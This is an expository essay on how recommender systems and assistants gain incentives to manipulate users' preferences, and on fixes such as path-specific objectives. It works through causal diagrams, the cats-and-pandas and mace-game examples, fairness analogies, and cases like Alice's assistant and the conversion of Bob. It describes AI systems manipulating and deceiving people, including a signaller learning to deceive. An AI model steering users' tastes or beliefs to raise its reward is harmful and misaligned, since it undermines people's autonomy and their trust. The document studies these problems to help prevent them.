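Removing arrows from the model does not remove them from the world, so posts can still change preferences as a side effect.

### Two places to cut

The recommender's incentive to change preferences comes from the causal path that runs from posts through preferences to clicks, and breaking that path either before or after preferences removes the incentive. Everitt and colleagues' redesign uses a separately trained preference model to cut the arrow from the influenced preferences to the reward, while Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows into preferences.

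If a designer only cut the arrow from the user's tastes to the reward, the recommender would have no incentive to pick suitable posts. Everitt and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on a model of the user's original preferences. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, in which the default keeps preferences fixed.

The frozen model has to describe the original user, and Everitt and colleagues warn against "baking in" the effect of earlier posts. In the panda example, if a platform has shown five pandas to everyone, its log contains 2.6 panda posts and 2.0 clicks per user. A model trained on that log would predict a 77 percent chance of a click on a panda, although a new user clicks only 40 percent of the time. The reward would then favour pandas over cats, and the recommender would keep changing users' opinions even though the diagram contained no path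 through those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own, which would return the estimate to 40 percent.

The two cuts also differ when preferences lead to clicks in more than one way. Suppose people who come to like pandas also follow a panda account, whose posts bring further clicks. If the designer replaces the user's opinion only where the reward refers to it, a path stays open from the recommended posts to the opinion, then to the followed account, and then to the clicks. Cutting the arrows into the opinion closes both routes, but the designer then has to find every way the recommender can affect the opinion, which may be as hard as finding every way the opinion affects clicks.

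Cutting the arrows into preferences also lets preferences keep developing in the simulation. If a user's interest in football would fade after the season under the default, the forecast can include that, whereas a model with frozen preferences would keep scoring posts as if the user were still a fan.

### Cutting too much

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested what happens when a designer removes all of an agent's influence on someone else's decision. They used two small games in which a signaller has information that a second player lacks. Before training the signaller, they removed the causal arrow from its move to the second player's decision.

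In one game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and either defends or retreats. The second player sees the move and attacks if the signaller retreats. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Without any safeguard, it learns to always defend, so the second player can't tell whether it is weak or strong. With the arrow removed, it can no longer gain by deterring an attack, so it learns to retreat when weak. This honest behaviour lowers its average score only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

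In the other game, the second player has to guess a number that only the signaller knows, and the signaller can affect its own score only through that guess. Usually the signaller does best when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. Removing the arrow prevents deception here too, but it also makes all the signaller's policies equally good, so the signaller learns nothing, not even to report the number honestly.

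Sahbane and colleagues got better results from an alternative called shielding, which checks each new policy for deception before adopting it. The shielded signaller learned the best honest policy in both games. But the check went through every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games, and shielding needed a safe starting policy.

A recommender is usually closer to the first game, because it can get clicks by serving users' existing tastes. Recommenders that lead users by small steps towards a target item are closer to the second.

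### Cats and pandas under the new objective

In the panda example, the default could be to show five cats. Users who see only cats stay cold towards pandas, so the objective scores every option as if the user felt that way. Five cats score 0.969 and five pandas score 0.660. Showing cats then pandas, or pandas then cats, scores in between, so the recommender shows five cats.

Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that any total effect is the sum of the effect along a chosen set of paths and the effect along the rest. For a switch from cats to pandas, the three figures are:

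| Effect on clicks per user | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the user's opinion | 0.660 − 0.969 | −0.309 |
| Through the user's opinion | 2.000 − 0.660 | +1.340 |
| Total | 2.000 − 0.969 | +1.031 |

An ordinary click-maximising recommender acts on the total and shows pandas. A recommender with the path-specific objective acts only on the first row.

The size of the effect through opinion depends on how the designer measures it. The designer could instead keep showing cats but give each user the opinion that pandas would have produced. This wouldn't change the number of clicks, because users' opinions of pandas don't affect whether they click on cats. The change in clicks, here 0, is what Pearl calls the indirect effect of switching from cats to pandas. He shows that the direct and indirect effects of the same switch add up to the total effect in linear models, but not necessarily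 in others. Here they add up to −0.309, while the total effect is +1.031.

The missing 1.340 clicks occur only when the user has a new opinion and also sees panda posts. Subtracting the indirect effect, which is 0, from the total would leave those clicks in the objective, so the recommender would still show pandas. The path-specific objective excludes them because it scores the panda posts as if the user still held the old opinion.

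The objective also makes the best first post depend less on what comes later. Under the click objective, the best first post is a panda if pandas follow and a cat if cats follow. With opinions held cold throughout, a cat is the better start in both cases, scoring 0.82 to a panda's 0.66 if pandas follow and 0.97 to 0.78 if cats follow.

The reader who devised the cats and pandas example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) added that a recommender can only choose from the posts it has. If every available post changes people's opinions, their opinions will change whatever the objective. For example, a recommender with only panda posts would still convert 40 percent of its users.

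### An ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a very small simulated world. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always works, but the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path is much better, but a person is standing on it next to a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The delicate state is the person's position.

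| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1 point, and the episode ends | 1 point, and the episode ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the episode ends |
| Barge | Person ends up in the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path. The path-specific agent assumes by default that the person stays put. If the person is on the short path, then under this assumption the path is worthless and barging doesn't open it, so the agent takes the long path.

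Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected return, which subtracts 11 points for barging. The agents never saw this correction.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Path-specific objective | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | n/a | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

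The path-specific agent earns a tenth of the standard agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as correct, because the reward leaves out something people care about. They also concede that a penalty for barging would work just as well in such a simple world. Any penalty above 9 points would be enough. The method is for cases where nobody can specify the penalty. The experiment confirms the reasoning in a world where the designers know every rule and the default is obvious, so it is little evidence of how well the method would work with real users.

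In the last row, the agent has a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, and sometimes barges by accident. The gap between its reward and its corrected return implies that this happened in about 5 percent of runs. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path and collects 10 points. Each decision starts from the current state, so the default is now that the person stays in the river, and under that default the short path earns full credit. An agent that still took the long path would have a lower corrected return, since the harm has already happened and the ice cream would melt as well.

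A recommender needs the same flexibility, because people's tastes change for reasons unrelated to it. Someone who falls in love with pandas at the zoo should start getting panda posts. But a recommender that starts from current tastes also adapts to tastes it produced itself. Suppose it picks the first post at random for some users, as many systems do to learn, and a tenth of all users therefore get a panda first. Of these, 40 percent click and become fans, which is 4 percent of all users. The recommender then shows these fans pandas, and they click every one. It had no incentive to create the new taste, since a cat would have scored higher as the first post, but it still gains clicks from it.

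## Separating the influences to keep from the influences to exclude

A path-specific objective needs a diagram in which only some arrows count. So far a single node, the user's preferences, has represented everything the recommender shouldn't benefit from changing. But posts also affect what users know, what mood they are in, which habits they form and how much they trust the platform. The designer has to decide which of these get separate nodes and which nodes to protect. Farquhar and colleagues list this as one obstacle to using their method, because in real settings it is unclear how to "carve up reality".

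### Two tests for what to protect

Delicate state is both *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (easy to harm by deliberate influence). If a video site knows what it is willing to pay for the bandwidth its recommendations use, it can put that price in the reward, so bandwidth isn't subtle and doesn't need protection. People's mother tongues are subtle because nobody can rank them, but they don't need protection either, because a feed can't change them.

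The second test resembles the distinction in computing between safety and security. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before they delete a code repository prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the repository gone. Requiring a secret password would protect against both. A manipulable state has no such protection against deliberate change, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend their method mainly for manipulable states that are already safe from accidents.

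They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- **It has no ordering.** Users' political views are the obvious case.
- **The ordering is vague.** A music service might agree that broad tastes are better than narrow ones and still have no idea how much to charge its recommender for a lost love of jazz.
- **The reward is unenforceable.** If an agent can alter the mechanism that computes its reward, the altered mechanism may no longer punish it for doing so. A recommender that answers to user complaints is in a similar position, because users whose tastes it has changed may no longer want to complain.
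- **The reward is illegal.** Deliberately moving the price of an asset may be market manipulation. A recommender on a share-trading app could do this by showing everyone posts about the same small company.
- **The designer wants a division of labour.** Judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. Likewise, if a music service uses listeners' tastes to decide which catalogues to license, it may not want its recommender to steer those figures.

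The last two show that a recommender's delicate state can include things outside its users' minds, such as a share price.

### Preferences protected, loyalty not

Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has preferences, represented by its probability of clicking each type of article, and a separate loyalty value that determines how often its members visit. A click increases loyalty. They protect only the preferences. As intended, preferences drifted more slowly with the path-specific objective than under ordinary training, while loyalty changed about as fast.

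Suppose they had also protected loyalty. A recommender must choose between a misleading headline, which users click with probability 0.6, and a good article, which they click with probability 0.55. Users who see the headline return the next day with probability 0.3, and those who see the article return with probability 0.6. Each return visit brings one click.

| | Loyalty unprotected | Loyalty protected, default return rate 0.3 |
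|---|---|---|
| Misleading headline | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.90 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.90 |
| Good article | 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15 | 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85 |

With loyalty protected, the recommender gets no credit for the return visits that the good article earns, and it picks the headline.

Leaving loyalty unprotected also has a drawback, because the recommender can still gain by attracting people who are easy to please. Suppose half of a site's visitors click 90 percent of what they see and the other half click 50 percent, for an average of 70 percent. If the first group grows to 70 percent of visitors, the average rises to 78 percent, although nobody's preferences have changed. Farquhar and colleagues observe that, without their method, the simulated recommender both attracts predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable. Protecting preferences removes the incentive to change tastes but not the incentive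 to attract predictable users.

A designer might want to split loyalty further, separating users who return because the service is good from those who return out of a habit they regret. The simulation stores preferences and loyalties separately, so it was easy to protect one and not the other. A real platform records only visits and clicks, and both kinds of loyalty produce the same visits.

### Swords and maces

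In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman argue that protecting one part of a user's mind may achieve nothing if another part carries the same information. Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. They cite a patent for a system that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the opponent won because of the item, and buys it.

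The system's decision is the choice of opponent, and its utility is what the player spends. The designer doesn't want the system to profit by distorting the player's ranking of the weapons. The designer therefore follows the redesign by Everitt and colleagues and scores each opponent by what the player would spend with their original ranking, "everything else being equal". Armstrong and Gorman point out that this phrase has no meaning until the other variables are listed. They add a node for what the player learns about how to play. The designer is happy for the system to sell weapons by teaching people the game, so the system may profit from changes in the player's knowledge but not from changes in their ranking.

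In the first version of the game, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and the "Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom". The spoon is worse than either sword. The two swords are equally good, and the player knows this at the start, but the second is flashier and costs more, say $10 instead of $2. The system can choose between two equally skilled opponents, one with each sword.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Ranking after the match | Actual spending | Spending with the original ranking |
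|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords are useful | The swords are equal | $2 | $2 |
| Flashy sword | Swords are useful | The flashy sword is better | $10 | $2 |

An ordinary system chooses the opponent with the flashy sword. Under the modified objective, both opponents score $2, because a player who thinks the swords are equally good buys the cheaper one. The system therefore has no incentive to choose one opponent over the other. Armstrong and Gorman note that objectives of this kind often remove only part of the incentive for the bad policy and still permit it.

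In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. It is as good as the longsword but works differently, so a player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to fight with one. The opponent's weapon now changes the player's knowledge as well as the ranking, and the two always change together. Players who meet the longsword learn about swords, keep their original ranking and spend $2, while players who meet the mace learn about maces, overrate them and spend $10.

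To score the mace opponent, the system needs to know how much a player would spend after learning about maces without coming to overrate them. No such player appears in its data. Let $R$ be 1 if the player overrates the mace and 0 otherwise, and let $K$ be 1 if the player has learned to use it and 0 otherwise. Then the formula

$$\text{spending} = 2 + 8\,[\,wR + (1-w)K\,]$$

fits every observed player perfectly for any $w$ between 0 and 1, because $R$ and $K$ are always equal. The modified objective sets $R$ to 0, so the longsword opponent scores $2 and the mace opponent scores $2 + 8(1-w)$. The incentive to choose the mace disappears only if the system happens to learn $w = 1$. At $w = 0$ the modification does nothing at all, and the system behaves exactly as if it were trying to distort the ranking.

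Two mistakes could produce this result. If players buy the mace only because they overrate it, the true $w$ is 1 and the system's estimate is wrong. If they buy it partly because they now know how to use it, a lower $w$ may be correct. In that case the system is selling maces through knowledge, which the designer allowed by mistakenly leaving knowledge unprotected.

More data might help with the estimate, but players who learn about maces without changing their ranking may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. A system that relied on such players would choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist does. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that when the protected and unprotected parts of a user's mind carry information about each other, the modified objective will generally either leave some manipulation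 in place or make the system unpredictable.

They contrast this with Armstrong's older proposal, in which the system reasons as if some random future event had a fixed outcome. That event is independent of everything the system does now, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it. A user's tastes aren't independent in this way, because the posts that change them also change what the user knows and does.

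A news feed is likely to have the same problem. A series of articles about a tax dispute teaches readers who the politicians are and may also make them angrier about tax. Suppose the designer stops the recommender from using changes in anger to reach its objective but lets it use changes in knowledge. If the two rise together throughout the logged data, the recommender can learn that informed readers click more and keep showing the articles that make people angry.

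### Two replies

Everitt agreed in the post's discussion that side effects remain possible, particularly when the variable is statistically related to the utility. He said that he and his co-authors had begun to say "instrumental control incentive" to make the difference clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, since the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt agreed that there might be interesting subtleties there.

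Everitt's reply covers only a system that has the right causal model. If such a system knows that $w = 1$, it gains nothing by distorting the ranking, so any distortion is a side effect. A system that has learned the wrong $w$ is rewarded for the distortion, although the reward is labelled as something else, even if the diagram is proved to contain no path through the ranking. Farquhar and colleagues cite the argument and treat it as a question of whether the delicate state is stable.

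Holtman found Armstrong and Gorman's detailed diagram of the game odd because it has no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending, which implies that opponents affect spending only through knowledge and ranking. But an opponent could also win the match and steal all the player's possessions, and the player would then have to buy replacements. A system that couldn't profit from the player's ranking or knowledge might therefore still increase spending by matching beginners with opponents who steal.

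His own diagram keeps the direct arrow and adds one between knowledge and ranking, to show why they change together. He then protects both nodes, which removes the system's incentive to change either. He thinks this also partly solves the problem of improbable combinations, because the system no longer has to model a player who has learned about maces but kept the old ranking. However, the system then gets no credit for teaching anybody to play.

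A designer could keep taking influences out of the direct arrow, giving each its own node and protecting it. Holtman observes that every step weakens the system's ability to maximise spending. A designer willing to protect every influence could more simply choose opponents with a random number generator.

If a designer protects everything in the user's mind that a post can change, the recommender still gets credit for posts that suit the user as they would otherwise have been. It would go on showing cats to people who like cats. It would lose the gains that come from changing the user, including the return visits that a good article prompts. Its choices would become random only if the designer also stopped counting a post's immediate appeal. So when two parts of a user's mind can't be told apart in the data, the designer can protect both and the recommender will still work, though without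 the gains that come from changing either part.

### An incentive can disappear from the drawing

Another commenter suggested that the game example works only because every path from opponent to spending passes through a named node. Holtman answered that whether to include a node in the middle of an arrow is a choice about the level of detail. Replacing "opponent, then knowledge, then spending" with a single arrow from opponent to spending gives a model that makes the same predictions.

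The choice of which node to call the utility carries more risk. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives an example that he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. A system uses Q-learning to act in a world with two time steps. If the diagram shows an agent that chooses an action to maximise the eventual reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to control the next state. The analyst could instead treat the agent as the part of the program that picks the action with the highest *predicted* reward. The program computes this prediction from the current state and the action alone, so the next state is no longer on a path to the utility. The agent's effect on the next state then looks like a side effect, although the physical system is the same and, as Carey says, any harmful influence may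 still be finely tuned to the agent's objective.

Many recommenders choose posts using a learned prediction. Suppose one predicts the total clicks that will follow from each first post and shows the post with the highest prediction. If it has learned from users who went on to see four more panda posts, it predicts 2.0 clicks for a panda and 1.3 for a cat. A diagram with the prediction as its utility has no path through the user's opinion of pandas, yet the prediction is higher for the panda only because that opinion changes. An analyst therefore has to trace the prediction back to the clicks that trained it. Carey hopes that further research will make the analysis less sensitive to choices such as what the diagram uses as its utility.

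### Fair and unfair paths

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms also have to decide which causal paths are acceptable. Their best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) recount the explanation that women applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. One causal path runs directly from gender to the admission decision, and another goes through the choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect through department choice as "not unfair".

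A 1996 court ruling, quoted in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017), had already drawn a similar line. The ruling's test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". For a female applicant, Nabi and Shpitser read this as asking what would have happened had she been a man with the job qualifications she has as a woman. This is a nested potential response, like the one in which a user sees panda posts but has the opinion that cat posts would have produced. Someone has to decide what belongs to "everything else", and Armstrong and Gorman raise the same question about the game.

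Nabi and Shpitser say that whether a path is acceptable depends on the field. A path from gender through a physical fitness test to a hiring decision may be acceptable for construction work but not for accounting. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) similarly treats the path from race through education and test scores to college admission as one that may be legitimate in some circumstances. A recommender's designer might likewise let a language-learning app benefit from what its users learn, but protect the same node on a site that sells supplements.

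Kilbertus and colleagues call judging every path separately "tedious in practice", so they label variables instead and describe two ways of treating paths with no labelled variable. A sceptic counts every path from the protected attribute to the decision as discriminatory unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, such as department choice, whose dependence on the attribute people accept. A benevolent analyst accepts every path unless it passes through a *proxy* for the attribute, such as a name. Farquhar and colleagues' division resembles the benevolent rule, because anything the designer doesn't mark as delicate counts as robust. A sceptical designer would credit a recommender only for gains along listed paths, such as the fit between a post and the user's existing tastes. If the designer forgets to label a variable, the recommender can exploit it under the benevolent rule, while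 the operator loses some clicks under the sceptical one.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no test based only on observed data can settle in general whether a predictor discriminates in the sceptic's sense, even after someone has labelled the resolving variables. They construct two causal structures that produce exactly the same data, but the best predictor discriminates in only one of them. The mace game has the same difficulty, since its data fit both a world in which ranking drives sales and one in which knowledge does. For fairness, Nabi and Shpitser conclude that if the data and assumptions don't determine the effect along the forbidden path, nobody can remove it without further assumptions. They would rather admit failure than apply an improper correction.

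Fairness research also has a technique for variables that mix acceptable and unacceptable influence. Suppose gender affects an interview score both directly, which is unfair, and through department choice, which is fair. In their linear example, Kilbertus and colleagues show that a predictor without access to gender can avoid the unfair part only by dropping the score, which also discards the fair part. A predictor with access to gender can subtract the direct effect and keep the rest. Chiappa and Gillam generalise this idea by estimating what is particular to each person, then recomputing the mixed variable as if the sensitive attribute had its baseline value along the unfair paths. How much to correct depends on which paths are labelled unfair. According to *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), the prediction can use an applicant's department as it stands if the path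 from gender to department is fair, but the department variable needs correcting too if that path is unfair.

A recommender's click history is a mixed variable of this kind, since it reflects both the user's own tastes and the tastes that earlier recommendations produced. Suppose each cooking video shown beyond the default number adds 0.2 to a user's weekly clicks on cooking videos. Two users have each seen ten extra videos, and one now clicks on seven cooking videos a week and the other on three. Subtracting the two clicks the extra videos produced leaves five and one. This correction keeps the difference between the users, which a designer would lose by discarding the history. But it requires the figure of 0.2 and a record of what each user saw, and it assumes the videos affected both users equally.

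Two differences make the recommender's case harder. Department and test score are recorded in an admissions file, but knowledge, taste and habit are the designer's labels for things that nobody records directly. The recommender also searches for the highest-scoring action, so if its model gives too much credit to one kind of post, it will show that kind more often. A small error in a fairness correction, by comparison, may shift some admissions decisions slightly. Armstrong and Gorman expect the recommender's errors to favour the posts that were most profitable before the designer changed the objective.

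## Deciding which preference changes are legitimate

People often want their tastes to change. They take wine courses, read critics who teach them to enjoy difficult films, and ask friends to help them get into jazz. A recommender whose objective gives no credit for changing preferences has no incentive to help them.

Suppose a cook dislikes mushrooms but wishes she liked them. She clicks a pasta recipe with probability 0.6 and a mushroom recipe with probability 0.2. After seeing three mushroom recipes, she would like mushrooms and click them with probability 0.9. Over ten recipes, pasta brings 6.0 clicks and mushrooms bring $3 \times 0.2 + 7 \times 0.9 = 6.9$, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows her mushrooms. A path-specific objective whose default leaves her tastes unchanged gives ten mushroom recipes a score of only 2.0, so the recommender shows pasta and she continues to dislike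 mushrooms.

The click-maximiser helps her only by luck. If she never clicked more than half of the mushroom recipes, mushrooms would bring 4.1 clicks and it would show pasta too. It would also teach her a taste she would hate to have, if that brought more clicks.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, says that an AI system can err either by causing a change of values illegitimately or by preventing a legitimate one. To avoid both errors, a designer has to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns people whose moral judgments shift over time, concludes that this requires knowing what produced the change. The same shift in someone's answers may come from better-formed views or from noise, and the two call for different training methods.

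### Preferences about preferences

One answer is to ask users about their *meta-preferences*, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have or how those preferences may be changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the path-specific objective unsatisfactory because some users welcome the changes that content causes. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," they write. A causal diagram can show that a post changed someone's taste, but not whether the person welcomes the change.

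Ashton and Franklin distinguish several things a user might want. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. But people may be quite happy to keep a guilty pleasure, so the recommender also needs to know what preferences they would like to have in future. People also care how their preferences change. They generally approve of changes that come from learning or experience they sought out, and object when an outsider deliberately changes their preferences without permission.

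The cook's case is easy to judge by meta-preferences, which also tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch, but not whether they want to be healthy.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item is likely to affect them, much as film ratings warn about content, and let them decline it. This would require a good forecast of how a single item affects a single person, which nobody has. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who sees "1970s musicals" on the list could say that this was a one-off. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) imagine a simpler version in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, in which Meta asks users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and the recommender takes account of their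 answers. They add that some of these wishes conflict directly with platforms' interests, and that it may be wrong to respect some of them.

Ashton and Franklin also point out that a recommender required to obey meta-preferences could change those first. A video app might show its heaviest users a stream of clips mocking people who worry about screen time, and then serve them as much video as they now say they want. The path-specific objective would help here. A designer could treat the meta-preference as delicate state and score every action as if that preference had developed under the default, so that changing it would not raise the score.

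### Approval before and after

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her later satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing people's worries about their health works better than nagging them to eat well, so it soothes hers. Alice goes back to fast food, feels fine about it and approves of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she made the request.

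Approval afterwards is no evidence that the change was good, because the assistant produced the approval along with the change. If such approval were enough to make a change legitimate, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, and any influence strong enough to alter the standards people judge it by would also be legitimate.

Judging a change by whether the person approved of it beforehand avoids the circularity and gives the right answer about Alice, but it fails in other cases. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He would hate being one, so an assistant that acted on his prior approval would push him into a life he couldn't stand. They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and currently endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that follows his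 current approval will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later.

A designer could require approval at both times. That would exclude Alice's and Derek's changes, but it would also exclude Charlie's recovery, because he doesn't want it yet.

Another option is to assess the quality of the approval. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying a preference that a system has induced with a commitment that is informed, reflectively endorsed and open to revision. It warns of AI assistants that keep serving a person's stated goal while making it harder for the person to change that goal. Checking whether someone can still change their mind is useful for detecting lock-in through subscriptions, habits and isolation from other sources. But it misses a user whose preferences the recommender has changed and who could leave at any time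 but doesn't want to.

### Reasons and other routes

Whether a preference change is legitimate may depend on how it is brought about. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), persuasion can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, while manipulation often hides its purpose or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny. By this distinction, an article that changes a reader's mind with evidence would count as persuasion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a tactic that would count as manipulation, in which a recommender draws users into a long video series because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue.

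Some influence that bypasses reasons seems acceptable. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets affect smokers' emotions without giving them new information, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that the pictures aren't clearly manipulative. They also report that an existing definition of manipulation by language models may be too broad, since it might count a story as harmful because it plays on the reader's feelings.

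Influence through reasons can be manipulative. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about recent crashes that really happened. This case matters more for a recommender than the cigarette packets do, because a recommender's function is to choose which true things people see.

The criterion that only changes through reasons are legitimate also fits taste poorly. People come to like mushrooms by trying them a few times, not by reasoning about them. Most of the changes that people seek from music, food and film would fail the criterion.

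### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four properties: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm. They doubt that any of the four properties is easy to apply.

A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. A test for manipulation based on this definition correctly flags the panda recommender, but misses a language model that manipulates people because it learned from novels full of manipulators. It also wrongly flags a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, because the program gets its reward by changing what pupils believe about maths, which it must do to be useful.

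*Intent* separates systematic manipulation from accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A recommender that tries out random posts while learning may harm someone covertly, in a way its objective happens to reward, and still not intend it. But there is no agreed way to measure intent. One definition they cite, modelled on criminal law, has four conditions:

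- The system had alternatives.
- It can observe when the result occurs.
- It foresees that its action will cause the result.
- The result benefits it.

A recommender that records only clicks arguably fails the second condition, since it never observes users' opinions of pandas. It would then count as not intending to change those opinions, even though the clicks it gets depend on the change.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They say that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. Ashton and Franklin argue that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. They seem to be right. Many people know that autoplay exists to keep them watching and resent it, but they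 keep watching without having agreed to the influence or being forced.

Covertness is also hard to measure. Users may not know that there is an algorithm, how it was trained or how it decides, and it isn't obvious which kind of ignorance matters. Asking users whether a system tried to change them may prompt them to say yes.

One definition says an action *harms* a person if they would have been better off without it, so applying this definition means judging what would have happened otherwise and which outcome is better. If a news feed moves a reader to the right, people will disagree about whether that harmed the reader. Harm and manipulation also don't always go together. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of donors, largely because changing a default takes effort. Many people think this increase is good, even though it doesn't come from anyone's deliberation.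 Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that the method of Farquhar and colleagues leaves such judgments hidden in the choice of default and of delicate state, rather than avoiding them.

Someone building a recommender can change its incentives without settling what manipulation is, which gives incentive a practical advantage over the other three. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn to come from incentives in training, so removing those incentives should help, even though it can't solve the whole problem.

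### Which preferences should do the scoring

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue more generally that there may be no satisfactory rule for what a system should do, even if we know exactly what a person would want in every state of mind and exactly how the system's actions would change that state of mind.

Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, adds one element to the standard model of repeated choice. Besides the state of the world $s_t$, there is a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ influences both:

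$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good according to one state and bad according to another. If no policy is best according to every reachable $\theta$, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*. The cats and pandas problem is normatively ambiguous if we treat clicks as the reward, because users who are cold towards pandas do best with five cats and users who are warm towards them do best with five pandas.

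The main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently never wants to see conspiracy content and values being shown it at −100. Once converted, he always wants to see it and values it at 100. Whenever the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0 and the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at each moment, which is roughly what a recommender does when it uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement. Converting him then scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step. Over two steps the total is 0, the same as leaving him alone. Over three or more steps the total is positive, so the system converts him.

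Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the person can't return from the second to the first. If the person's average long-run evaluation can be higher after the change than the best achievable without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

The judgment that converted Bob's opinion shouldn't count comes from the story, not from the mathematics. If the action were instead a physiotherapy session, which a patient hates at first and later comes to value, the numbers and arrows could be identical, yet many people would want the system to go ahead. A rule that looks only at the formal structure would therefore get at least one of the two cases wrong. Causal influence diagrams have the same limitation. They show which preference changes a recommender can use to reach its objective, but people have to decide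 separately which of those changes are acceptable.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences score each moment:

| Rule | Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The preferences they end up with | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
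| Initial reward | The preferences they started with | Locks people in, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | The preferences they would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet, and can't help anyone improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their preferences at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often leaves nothing to do |
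| Myopic reward | Their preferences at that step, looking no further ahead | Rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set they could come to have | Often leaves nothing to do |

They place the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues under natural shifts, though the match isn't exact. The natural-shifts rule replaces the person's preferences only where they enter the reward, while Farquhar and colleagues also replace them wherever they affect the rest of the world. Derek's case is a problem for both. Without the assistant, he would go on dreaming of poetry and never write any. An objective that uses the dreamer's preferences gives the highest score for making him a poet, and it ignores the misery that follows because that misery reflects preferences he wouldn't otherwise have had.

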